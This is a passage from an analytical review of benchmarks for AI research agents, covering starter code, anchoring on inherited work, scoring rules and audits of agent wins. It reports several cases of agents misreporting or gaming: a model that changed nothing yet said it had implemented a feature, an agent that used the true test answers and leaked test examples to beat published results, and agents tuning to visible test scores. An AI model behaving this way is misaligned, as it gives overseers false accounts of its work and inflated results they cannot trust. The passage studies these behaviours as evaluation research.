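Another way to study the value of existing code is to take away the code agents have already written. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) did this on 30 Kaggle competitions. Its system runs eight agents at once, each with its own processor, and normally gives an agent one or two of the best solutions found so far to improve or combine. In the restart version, agents started every attempt from scratch with no memory of earlier ones, and the system submitted the solution that scored best on validation data.

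Hambardzumyan and colleagues report percentile ranks, where 100 means first place on the human leaderboard. After 3 hours, the normal system averaged 59.9 and the restart version 54.7. After 24 hours, the scores were 71.8 and 64.0. After 72 hours, they were 76.0 and 65.2, so the gap grew from 5.2 points to 10.8. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 3-hour gap could easily be chance, but the 72-hour gap probably isn't.

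The restart version gained only 1.2 points in its last 48 hours. It used eight processors but finished with about the same score as a single processor that built on its own earlier solutions (63.5). Fresh attempts are useful for finding a decent solution quickly, but making more of them is a poor way to improve it.

This is good evidence that working code is valuable to an agent, but the agents wrote that code themselves, and neither version gave them a solution at the start. Restarting also hid the scores and error messages from previous attempts, though losing the code probably mattered more. When Cai and colleagues cleared an agent's chat history and kept its files, its scores went up.

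The result also suggests that starter code may matter less in long runs. Agents that can build on their own work usually beat a simple baseline within a few hours, so starter code might have a large effect in a three-hour benchmark and almost none in a three-day one. This is a guess, because neither version of the experiment gave the agents a solution.

### The same task with and without existing work

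*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison for ordinary software engineering. It gave five recent models the same requests, hidden tests and budgets from two different starting points. In one condition, the models started from the original software. In the other, they started from a version that included work by an earlier agent, which had declared the task finished although its work still failed some of the hidden tests. The models weren't told about the failure.

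On the larger of two sets of tasks, the inherited work typically passed 98.4% of the hidden tests already. One might expect this to make the job much easier, but every model did far worse:

| Model | Success from the original software | Success from inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
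| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

The models tended to treat the inherited work as defining the task. They could have discarded it and started again, but no run did. In the failed runs, they kept 86% to 99% of the earlier agent's lines. Li and colleagues also looked at files that the correct solution changes but the earlier agent had left alone. The models changed these files in 40% to 48% of runs that started from the original software, but in only 7% to 15% of runs that started from inherited work, even though they often opened the files. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the inherited code, ran the visible tests, changed nothing and reported that it had implemented the feature.

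This is stronger evidence for anchoring than anything from research benchmarks, and it comes from current models. But the percentages don't apply to starter code, because Li and colleagues selected only work that looked finished and was wrong. Their experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of having code from the effect of having misleading code. A research benchmark usually presents its starter code as something to beat, and an agent that changed nothing would see from its validation scores that it had made no progress.

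The change in rankings may carry over better to research tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash beat Qwen 3.8 Flash by 17.8 points when starting from the original software, but lost by 15.2 when starting from inherited work. If something similar happens there, supplying starter code could change which agent scores highest, as well as the scores themselves.

### Why comparing benchmarks does not settle it

Since some benchmarks supply starter code and others don't, it is tempting to compare their results. But it is surprisingly hard even to establish which benchmarks belong in which group. In the comparison table by Lupidi and colleagues, the entries for MLGym, PostTrainBench and the speedrunning benchmark have already proved doubtful. For seven benchmarks, there is enough information to check the column, which is headed "No Baseline":

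| Benchmark | "No Baseline" | Does the agent get a working solution? |
|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | Yes | No |
| MLE-bench | Yes | No |
| Speedrunning benchmark | Yes | Yes, the previous record's script |
| MLGym | Yes | Apparently, since agents improve "given baselines" |
| RE-Bench | No | Yes, a starting solution |
| PaperBench | No | No, the agent writes all the code |
| PostTrainBench | No | No, there is "no starter code" |

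Going by the heading, the column is right about three of the seven. The caption defines the column as whether the agent "has access to a baseline solution", the opposite of what the heading suggests. On that definition the column is right about the other four, but AIRS-Bench would then supply a baseline, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

The entry for PaperBench could be defended by counting the paper it supplies as a kind of solution, although Kim and colleagues describe the benchmark as replication "from scratch". No similar reading explains the entries for the speedrunning benchmark or PostTrainBench. Anyone who used this column to sort benchmarks into two groups and compare their average scores would have both kinds of benchmark in each group.

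Even with correct labels, benchmarks would still differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to show much about the effect of starter code. ResearchGym and FML-bench both supply working code, yet their results are very different. A difference between a benchmark with starter code and one without it could therefore have other causes.

Agents on AIRS-Bench, with no starter code, beat the published best on 4 of 20 tasks, while GPT-5 on ResearchGym, with good starter code, beat the published method on only one measure of one task in five. This difference doesn't show that taking code away makes agents better at research, because the tasks, models, time limits, number of attempts and quality of the published results also differed.

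FML-bench measures improvement over the supplied baseline and counts anything worse as zero, while ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the published method's. An agent that returns the starter code unchanged gets 0 on FML-bench's scale, but would get about 0.99 on ResearchGym's scale for the forgetting task. An agent that wrote an equally good program without starter code would get the same two scores, although it had done much more work.

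A search of the literature found no experiment that gives research agents the same machine learning tasks and the same budget, with and without starter code. One may exist, and such an experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run. ResearchGym could delete the baseline methods from its five tasks and leave the data and evaluation scripts in place. AIRS-Bench could do the reverse and add a simple working program to each task. Both experiments would have to compare final test scores, because improvement over the starter code isn't meaningful for an agent that never received it. They should also report failed runs separately. Otherwise, a benefit from easier set-up could hide harm from anchoring, and the average might show no effect.

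## How do agents perform when they start with nothing?

AIRS-Bench withholds starter code on all 20 of its tasks, so its results are the most direct evidence of what agents can do without it. In February 2026, the best of 14 agents averaged 0.40 on a scale where 0 matches the worst run by any agent and 1 matches the best published result. By August, a newer agent had reached 0.73. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how Lupidi and colleagues chose the tasks and how often agents scored zero because they submitted nothing the grader could read.

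### The tasks and the tools

Lupidi and colleagues began with the leaderboards on PapersWithCode, a website that tracked the best published results in machine learning. They looked for datasets that had a leading result from 2020 to 2025 and separate training and test data. They checked each result against its paper and replaced it if they could find a better one. This gave them about 100 tasks, and they kept 20, which came from 17 papers.

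Nine of the 20 tasks involve reading or classifying text, five predicting the properties of molecules, three forecasting, and two computer code. The last is the set of SVAMP word problems. The tasks are a little less varied than these counts suggest. Two of the text tasks use the same sentence pairs, from the SICK dataset, and four of the five molecule tasks use the QM9 dataset, so an agent that happens to be good at QM9 gets credit for it four times.

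Saying that the agents start with nothing is also a slight exaggeration, since they have the store of pretrained models. Lupidi and colleagues write that the newest dates from 2021, although their list includes Flan-T5, from 2022, and BGE v1.5, a text-matching model from 2023. Several of the stored models had already been trained on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset that is one of the 20 tasks. Agents could also download other models, and were told so in their prompts, but they weren't given a program that used any of these models.

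The 14 agents combined six language models with three scaffolds. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, two sizes of gpt-oss, Devstral and Code World Model (CWM), and all six were behind the frontier even in February. The One-Shot scaffold allows a single attempt at a solution. Greedy is the tree search that drafts, debugs and improves programs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and commands in a single sequence, and Lupidi and colleagues tried it with only two of the models.

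### Cutting 100 tasks to 20

At 24 hours a run, testing one agent ten times on 20 tasks can take 4,800 hours of processor time, and testing it on all 100 would take about 24,000. Lupidi and colleagues wanted a smaller set that would roughly preserve each agent's average score, the agents' ranking, and each subject area's share of the tasks.

They sorted the full pool into four bands of about 25 tasks, from easy to expert, according to how well the agents had done. They chose to take 4 easy, 7 medium, 5 hard and 4 expert tasks, and used search programs to try many combinations. For each combination, they calculated how far every agent's average on the 20 tasks was from its average on the full pool. With the best combination, the difference was 0.004 for a typical agent and no more than 0.02 for any agent.

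This is a very close match, but a search like this was almost certain to find one. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 20 tasks in those proportions, and the search had to match only one average per agent. Lupidi and colleagues also checked the match on the same agents they had used to choose the tasks. The evidence would be stronger if they had left a few agents out of the selection and the 20 tasks had still matched those agents' averages.

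A bigger problem for anyone testing a strong agent today is that nearly every agent scored close to zero on the hardest tasks in the pool. The selection therefore could not distinguish tasks that a better agent would soon solve from tasks that agents would fail for years. Even if the 20 tasks ranked the agents of February 2026 as the full pool would have, they may rank later agents differently from the full pool.

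### One attempt against many

On average, the 14 agents made a valid submission in 55.1% of their runs, with each agent counted equally. A chart caption in the same paper gives 59.3%, probably because it pools all the runs and so gives more weight to agents with more of them. Causes of failure included badly formatted submissions, intermediate results that the agent hadn't saved, and histories too long for the model to handle.

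Tree search helped every model a great deal. Each cell in the table below shows the result for a single attempt, followed by the result for tree search. The last column is the average score divided by the share of valid submissions.

| Model | Valid submissions | Average score | Score per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% → 80.0% | 0.16 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0% → 84.0% | 0.08 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.48 |
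| o3-mini | 64.0% → 85.6% | 0.17 → 0.39 | 0.27 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 18.3% → 78.1% | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.40 |
| CWM | 12.3% → 73.5% | 0.04 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.39 |
| Devstral | 5.8% → 50.0% | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.31 → 0.36 |

Tree search multiplied the average score of gpt-oss-120b by 2.5, but the last column shows that the score of a typical valid submission barely changed. Nearly all of the gain came from producing valid submissions more often. For o3-mini, which usually produced a valid submission on its first attempt, much more of the gain came from better solutions.

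These figures are only a rough guide to quality, because an agent's valid submissions may come mostly from tasks where scores are usually high. If single attempts produced valid submissions mostly on such tasks, the table overstates their quality.

The comparison is also unfair to single attempts because each could use at most 4 hours of computing, while tree search had 24. In addition, under the first-draft prompt, the agent must keep its design "relatively simple", without combining models or tuning settings. That is sensible for the first step of a long search, but it makes the first draft a poor measure of how good a single attempt could be.

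With CWM, ReAct scored slightly higher than tree search (0.30 against 0.29), but with GPT-4o it scored much lower (0.18 against 0.31). The scaffold may not be the only reason for these differences, because ReAct ran in different software and had a limit of one hour per command, while tree search had a limit of four hours per solution.

### When failure counts as zero

Lupidi and colleagues score a failed run as 0 and include it in the average. An agent that always submits and typically scores 0.4 therefore gets the same average as one that submits half the time and typically scores 0.8 when it does. A low average can reflect either mediocre research or frequent failure to submit.

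A single attempt by gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.16, close to the 0.18 averaged by ReAct with GPT-4o. But gpt-oss-120b made a valid submission 32.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for ReAct. Counting only valid submissions, gpt-oss-120b averaged about 0.50 and ReAct about 0.22.

There is a reasonable case for counting failures as zero. A researcher who never delivers a result is not much use, and leaving failed runs out of the average would reward agents that give up on hard tasks. Lupidi and colleagues also report the rate of valid submissions, so readers can distinguish how often agents fail from how well they do when they submit something valid.

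An agent that submits nothing scores 0, the same as the worst valid run, which would encourage agents to take risks. Lupidi and colleagues note that the most reliable agents did not always get the best scores, and suggest that a willingness to take risks may pay off. ReAct with CWM, for example, made valid submissions 91% of the time, more than any other agent, but finished fifth.

*NatureBench* (2026), which asks agents to match results from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, uses a harsher rule. Matching the published result scores 0, and a missing submission scores −1. This still combines reliability and quality in one number, but two benchmarks could rank the same agents differently just because they penalize failure differently.

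The problem matters more when a benchmark withholds starter code. An agent given a working program can ordinarily produce a valid file from the start, and would have to break something to fail. Without that program, some of the difference between agents will always come from whether they finished. A designer could reduce this effect without giving away a method by supplying a dummy submission with the right number of rows and meaningless answers, but AIRS-Bench does not supply one.

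### The hardest tasks hardly separate the agents

Lupidi and colleagues rank the 20 tasks by their average score across all agents and divide them into four groups of five:

| Tasks | Tree search | ReAct | One attempt | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest five | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Second five | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Third five | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Hardest five | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

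Tree search beats a single attempt by 0.56 on the easiest tasks but by only 0.02 on the hardest, where ReAct scores slightly higher than both. Scores on the hardest tasks are all near the minimum, which may hide large differences in how the agents approach a hard problem.

The five easiest of the benchmark's 20 tasks account for 58% of the gap between tree search and single attempts, while the five hardest account for only about 2%. The ranking of these agents by average score therefore depends mostly on the easier half of the tasks.

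The five "easiest" tasks here were the ones on which repeated attempts helped most. They were not especially easy for an agent with only one attempt: single attempts did worse on them (0.11) than on the next five (0.16).

The five hardest tasks are forecasting visits to web pages, finding the code that matches a description, answering questions about financial reports, writing programs for coding challenges, and solving the math word problems in SVAMP. The average score rounded to 0.00 on the financial questions and the coding challenges, and to 0.01 on SVAMP. On a linear version of the score, the SVAMP average was 0.03. If the worst run got every problem wrong, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 3%, counting failures as zero.

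Three percent is a remarkably low score for primary school arithmetic. GPT-4o or o3-mini could easily answer most of these questions, but the agents weren't allowed to answer them directly, and the models they could easily use were far weaker than GPT-4, which produced the best published result. A low score on this task may therefore have depended less on an agent's research ability than on which models it thought to use.

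The choice of tasks also made a floor effect likely. About a quarter of the full pool was nearly impossible for these agents, so any 20 tasks that reproduced their averages would probably need a similar share of such tasks. Including them may still be reasonable, because a task on which every current agent scores zero gives no information now but may be the most useful one in the set a year later. In the meantime, the benchmark is less precise, because a quarter of the computing time goes to tasks that can't separate the agents.

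### The four tasks on which an agent won

On four of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the published best:

| Task | Published best | Best run | How the best run did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK, classifying sentence pairs | 90.5% | 93.1% | Two language models combined by a third model |
| SICK, rating similarity | 0.85 | 0.89 | Weighted average of three models |
| WinoGrande, working out what a word refers to | 85% | 88% | One model, trained in the ordinary way |
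| Rideshare, forecasting (lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | A recurrent neural network |

These are the best of at least 140 attempts per task, since each of the 14 agents had at least ten runs. Only 1.58% of results beat the published best. Lupidi and colleagues also gave the agents chess-style ratings, counting the published results as another player. The published results were rated 1674 and the best agent 1146, which means the agent should win about one comparison in 22.

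Some of the targets were also easier to beat than "published best" suggests. The published WinoGrande result dates from 2020, and the agent beat it with DeBERTa-v3-large, which came out later. The published Rideshare result came from a general forecasting model that had never trained on the Rideshare data, while the agent trained its model on that data.

The SICK classification result is the one that Lupidi and colleagues examine most closely, and they call it "an original solution". The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. To get the published 90.5%, researchers took RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and continued its training on SICK. Tree search with gpt-oss-120b found a more elaborate method:

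1. The agent divided the training pairs into five parts. It trained RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large five times each, leaving out a different part every time.
2. Each trained model scored the three possible answers for the pairs it had not seen.
3. The agent put the two models' scores together, which gave six numbers for each pair, and trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) to turn the six numbers into an answer.
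4. For the test pairs, it averaged the scores from the five versions of each model and passed the averages to the logistic regression.

Leaving out a part each time is important because models tend to be overconfident about examples they have trained on, and a logistic regression fitted to those scores would give them too much weight. The agent did this correctly, and the method cut the error rate from 9.5% to 6.9%. SICK has about 4,900 test pairs, so an improvement of this size is very unlikely to be luck.

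Nobody told the agent to do this, and it may be new for this dataset, but the technique isn't new to machine learning. It's called stacking, David Wolpert described it in 1992, and Kaggle competitors use it all the time. The scaffold's prompts address the agent as "a Kaggle grandmaster", so it's not surprising that it used a common Kaggle technique.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from stacking. DeBERTa-v3-large is a stronger model than RoBERTa, and on WinoGrande it beat the published best on its own. Lupidi and colleagues don't report a SICK score for DeBERTa alone. If it were 92.5%, for example, most of the improvement would have come from choosing a better off-the-shelf model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose own agent later beat the SICK results with models already trained on very similar tasks, describe the outcome as "more reflective of model selection than methodological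 innovation".

The published result wasn't a serious attempt at a record either. *Curing the SICK and other NLI maladies* (Kalouli et al., 2023), which reported it, is mainly about problems with datasets of this kind. A competent engineer who wanted to beat 90.5% might well have tried a newer model and an ensemble first. The agent's work was good engineering, and finding this approach without starter code was an achievement for a system of its time, but it is a weak example of original research.

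The scaffold leaves limited room for originality. When the agent improves a program, the prompt tells it to propose only "a single actionable improvement", small enough to test by itself.

### Results since February

Later agents have done much better. In March, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built on Gemini 3 beat the best published results on six tasks, using methods that passed their audit. The most recent AIRS-Bench scores found in a literature search are from *AI Research Preference Models* (August 2026), where the unguided agent averaged 0.684 and the best agent averaged 0.729.

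In that paper, the agent can write a candidate program in minutes, but training the model the program describes can take hours. The agent therefore writes 15 candidates at each step and runs only one. A language model chooses which one by comparing the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, with earlier programs and their validation scores for reference.

In the simpler version, the judge only reads the candidates, and the average score rises from 0.684 to 0.711. In the other version, the judge can also run small experiments for about five minutes before deciding, and the score rises to 0.729. The prompt gives the judge a limit of 45 minutes, because it stopped too early when given the real limit. Both versions reach the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24.

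These gains are fairly small next to the variation between runs. A random run with either kind of judge had about a 59% chance of beating a random run without one, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50%. Choosing better among the candidates also wouldn't add much more. *AI Research Preference Models* tested an ideal judge that ran all 15 candidates without using any of the agent's time and picked the one with the best validation score, and the average was 0.748. To get much further, the agent would need better candidates or a different kind of search.

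The much larger change is from 0.40 in February to 0.684 in August, before any judge is involved. Both agents used the same basic tree search, with the same time limit and hardware. But at least three things had changed:

- The language model was Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer than any of the six in the February tests.
- The software held back a fixed set of validation data and did the scoring itself, so agents could no longer mislead themselves with a faulty or lucky validation score.
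- The agents made use of newer pretrained models.

SVAMP shows how much the last of these can matter. One of the August agents reached 95.7% on this task, above the published best of 94.2%, while the February agents had averaged about 3%. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, without any further training. The agent wrote a prompt telling the model to separate the relevant numbers from the distracting ones, had it solve each problem ten times, and submitted the most common answer. A better choice of pretrained model probably explains much of the improvement since February.

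The February and August averages may also be on slightly different scales. In both papers, 0 is the worst score that any agent got on a task, but *AI Research Preference Models* doesn't specify whether this means the worst of the February runs or the worst of its own. Suppose that the published best is 90% and an agent gets 80%. The agent's normalized score is 0.70 if the worst run got 0%, but 0.57 if the worst run got 50%.

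This probably doesn't explain the improvement. The February tests included some very weak agents, which would have set a low zero point. If the August paper used only its own, stronger agents, its zero point would usually be higher and its scores lower, so the true improvement would be larger than it looks. Still, the ratio of 0.684 to 0.40 doesn't reliably measure how much agents have improved.

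It is harder to say how much room for improvement is left. An average of 0.729 is well short of 1, but it comes from a model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. The search found no AIRS-Bench results for current frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which would very likely score higher, so the gap in August is best treated as an upper limit on the gap now. In February, Lupidi and colleagues could fairly describe their benchmark as "very far from saturated", but supporting that description today would require testing a frontier model.

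The nearest evidence about such models is *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026), which takes the code behind 48 computer science papers, deletes each paper's main contribution and tests whether agents can do as well as the deleted code. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. These agents had the rest of the code to work with, so the results can't show how they would do from an empty folder. Even with that code, all 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks, so a third of a benchmark for the strongest models of late 2026 still had a floor effect.

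## Does starting from nothing measure research ability?

An agent that starts from an empty folder can get a high score in several ways. It may have chosen a good approach or implemented an ordinary one well. It may also have remembered a solution from its language model's training data, or reused a model or dataset that somebody else made. Most good runs involve some of each, and the score doesn't show how much.

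Withholding starter code makes a test require more judgment and engineering, but it doesn't prevent agents from relying on recall and reuse. For example, the agent that reached 95.7% on SVAMP in August used some judgment in picking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the engineering was simple. Voting over repeated answers was a well-known technique that the agent didn't have to invent, and nearly all of the ability to do arithmetic came from the company that trained Qwen.

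### An audit of eleven wins

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Hambardzumyan and colleagues. In March 2026 they ran their agent three times on each AIRS-Bench task, with eight processors for about 72 hours. This is 24 times the processor time that Lupidi and colleagues had allowed. The agent beat the published best on 11 of the 20 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read through all of the solution code and judged six of the wins to be clean:

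| Task | What the agent relied on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Four properties of molecules (QM9) | Models trained from scratch | Clean |
| Forecasting (Rideshare) | Models trained from scratch | Clean |
| Working out what a word refers to (WinoGrande) | A general pretrained language model | Clean |
| Two sentence-pair tasks (SICK) | Models already trained on very similar tasks | Flagged |
| Coding challenges (APPS) | A model that had probably trained on these problems or similar ones | Flagged |
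| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | Extra training examples that were also the test examples | Flagged |
| Questions about financial reports (FinQA) | The true answers to test questions | Flagged |

Raw scores can be misleading. Someone who saw only the scores on the financial questions would have concluded that agents went from failing the task to doing it perfectly in a month. The average score rounded to 0.00 in February, and in March the agent answered every question correctly, while the best published result was 78%.

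Nobody had told the agent to cheat, and some of the flagged behavior isn't obviously cheating. Looking for more training data is normal, and the agent may not have known that the extra examples for the pronoun task were the test examples. A sensible engineer would also use a model already trained on similar sentence pairs, and Lupidi and colleagues told agents they could download models.

The number of clean wins depends on what counts as clean. There are five if only models trained from scratch count, and nine if everything counts except direct use of test data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues count six. One of their six is WinoGrande, a language task for which the agent used a pretrained model. It is an exception to the pattern they describe, in which the clean wins came from models trained from scratch and every win on a language task raised some concern.

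The agent's six clean wins were substantial. It cut the error by 8% to 29% on the four molecule tasks and by 10% on the forecasting task. However, the molecule tasks share one dataset, so the six wins come from only three datasets. The agent also used familiar methods, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare to how people compete on Kaggle, by combining several good models and tuning the details. They don't describe any of the methods as a fundamental advance.

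An agent that trains a model from scratch can still use a design it remembers. On three of the four molecule tasks, the agent trained DimeNet++ from scratch but didn't have to think of the design. Researchers had published this type of neural network in 2020 and tested it on QM9 itself.

An agent given no starter code still has access to existing solutions, because its language model was trained on much of the machine learning literature and the rest is on the internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues worry that this could distort results on Kaggle competitions too. Many winning solutions are public, so a longer search may just give the agent more chances to recall one.

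The same doubt applies to some of the progress since February. In the March tests, the agent scored 93.7% on SVAMP using a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues thought the model's training data had probably overlapped with the benchmark. The August agent used a related model. Its score may be valid, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, in which everything public is "fair game". Human researchers read the literature before they start, so an agent might as well begin with the best existing solution and try to improve it. This seems like good advice for doing research, but it makes the choice of target much more important, because an agent that is allowed to use everything published up to 2026 should have to beat the best work of 2026.

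### Old results are easy targets

The published best on AIRS-Bench is often older than that. For WinoGrande it is 85.4%, from a 2020 paper. The agent in the March tests got 90.4% with an ensemble of DeBERTa models, a relative improvement of 6%. In 2023, OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 with only five worked examples in the prompt. An agent that scored between 85.4% and 87.5% in 2026 would therefore beat the published best but do worse than a general-purpose model did three years earlier.

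Part of the improvement also comes from DeBERTa, which was not available when the 2020 record was set. Measuring the agent's own contribution would require repeating the 2020 method with DeBERTa and seeing how much of the gain remained. The audit did not include this test, so although nothing leaked, the WinoGrande result is weak evidence that the agent advanced the field.

An old target is still good for comparing agents with each other, since they all face the same one. It is misleading only when people treat beating it as a discovery.

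### Hiding the method as well as the code

*NatureBench* took more precautions to keep solutions away from the agent. It started with about 5,500 papers published in *Nature* family journals between 2022 and 2025, and turned 90 of them into tasks in fields such as protein biology and molecular design. Each task left out the paper's method and every file the method produced. The agent received a description of the problem and the data, and had four hours, at most one GPU and no web search.

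Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve agents tested. It matched or beat the published result on 43 of the 90 tasks, and beat it by more than 10% on 16. Most of the agents' successes came from treating a scientific problem as an ordinary prediction problem and applying standard machine learning. Only about 8% came from an alternative method based on reasoning about the science.

*NatureBench* attributes 45% of failures to choosing the wrong method and 24% to running out of time or computing power, which suggests that judgment is the main obstacle. Another result in the paper is evidence against this. In a check of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 received the original papers and instructions to reproduce their methods faithfully. It came within 5% of the published result, or better, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, and free to use any method, the same model fully matched the published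 result on 33.

If picking the wrong method were the main problem, the papers should have helped much more. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since an agent that has to copy a method can't replace it with a better one, and some of the methods may need more than four hours. But the comparison suggests that carrying out the right method was about as hard for this model as finding a method that worked.

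The benchmark has other weaknesses as a test of discovery:

- Turning off web search doesn't erase what a model learned in training, and a model from 2026 may well have read papers from 2022 to 2025.
- Agents could submit as often as they liked and see their test scores each time, so they could adjust their solutions to the test data. A language model checked for shortcuts afterwards and rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's submissions.
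- Many of the papers pursued several goals at once. An agent that cares only about the one metric that counts can beat such a paper without having a better method.

### Having someone else write the code

A cleaner way to isolate judgment is to have something other than the model do the engineering. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always built on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The model under test never sees the code, so it hardly matters whether any starter code exists. The coding agent is also a capable researcher, so another language model checks that each description doesn't leave research decisions to the coding agent.

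The benchmark has eight tasks in areas such as choosing data for training language models. Jaffe and Sherburn created them from scratch and keep them secret. Each run gets 40 hours of processor time. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent with the same budget, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s),

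where s is the final score of whichever run did worse, and C is the processor time needed to reach it. If the expert finishes with a score that the model had already reached after 20 of its 40 hours, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are so few tasks and the multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. (Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight.)

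This measure rewards speed, because a model gets no extra credit for how far it exceeds the expert's final score. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. But their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether separating the two jobs made a difference. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself, so engineering doesn't seem to have held this model back. But the uncertainty is large, and the coding agent was also Opus 4.8, so the test can't show whether separating the jobs would help a model that has good ideas but writes bad code.

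Older models behaved in *TasteVal* much as they had in MLGym, where they mostly tuned the baselines they were given. Models such as o1 typically got one solution working and then spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings, even though they had no coding to do and had come up with the solution themselves. So the MLGym models more likely tuned settings because they weren't good at other kinds of research than because starter code had anchored them.

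Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 final submissions with the existing literature, and it found none with a truly new component. It found none among the human experts' submissions either. Of the human solutions, 72% combined published techniques in a new way and 20% followed a standard recipe. It would be unfair to conclude from these tasks that models lack originality, since people with the same 40 hours showed no more of it.

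The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding which results to believe. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude rarely repeated an experiment.

All eight tasks give the researcher a clear validation score to improve, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four of the tasks that withheld the metric and the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts never attempted the harder versions, so the lower multipliers probably understate how the models compare with people. Still, both drops are in the expected direction, which matters for AIRS-Bench because it gives every agent the complete evaluation script.

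### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used no metric in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data has previously processed. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional processor time and full web access to write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed it. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

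Because the answers were unpublished, the agent couldn't remember them or look them up. It also had no code for the project at the start, so the test was about as close to starting from nothing as possible.

On the conference's six-point scale, the authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. Engineering was not the problem, since the agents fixed broken processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

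The agents went wrong in deciding what their results meant, not in their initial ideas. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early approaches, and the persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest score. But the persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six ways to detect a change in the data, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap".

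The agents could get reviews from other AI systems, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This is a problem for the argument for withholding starter code, which depends mostly on the choice of a first approach. These agents chose reasonable first approaches but were weak at judging evidence and knowing when to start again. A benchmark can test those abilities whether or not it supplies starter code.

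These results have several limitations. The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. A software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Perhaps most importantly, no human researcher worked on the same questions under the same six-day limit, and many good researchers would struggle to write an acceptable conference paper in that time.

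Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, though stronger models have come out since. The new agent used real data, while the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But the new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea.

Both studies tested Opus 4.8. In *TasteVal* it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best human experts, a difference well within the margin of error. In the shadow evaluations it produced two papers that experts rejected outright. The standards were very different, since a conference paper can take months of work. But the results are consistent with the model being good at choosing experiments when it could use a score to track its progress, and much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

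### Judging ideas without running them

A benchmark can also test judgment without any experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers agreeing with each other. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models did well at predicting the broad directions but much worse at predicting specific approaches.

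These tests remove engineering completely, but their serious drawback is that they reward a model for agreeing with researchers, who can be wrong. A brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of in 2026 would do badly on *IdeaTaste*. *TasteVal* has the advantage that somebody runs the experiments, so a strange idea that works gets full credit.

### Does engineering belong in the score?

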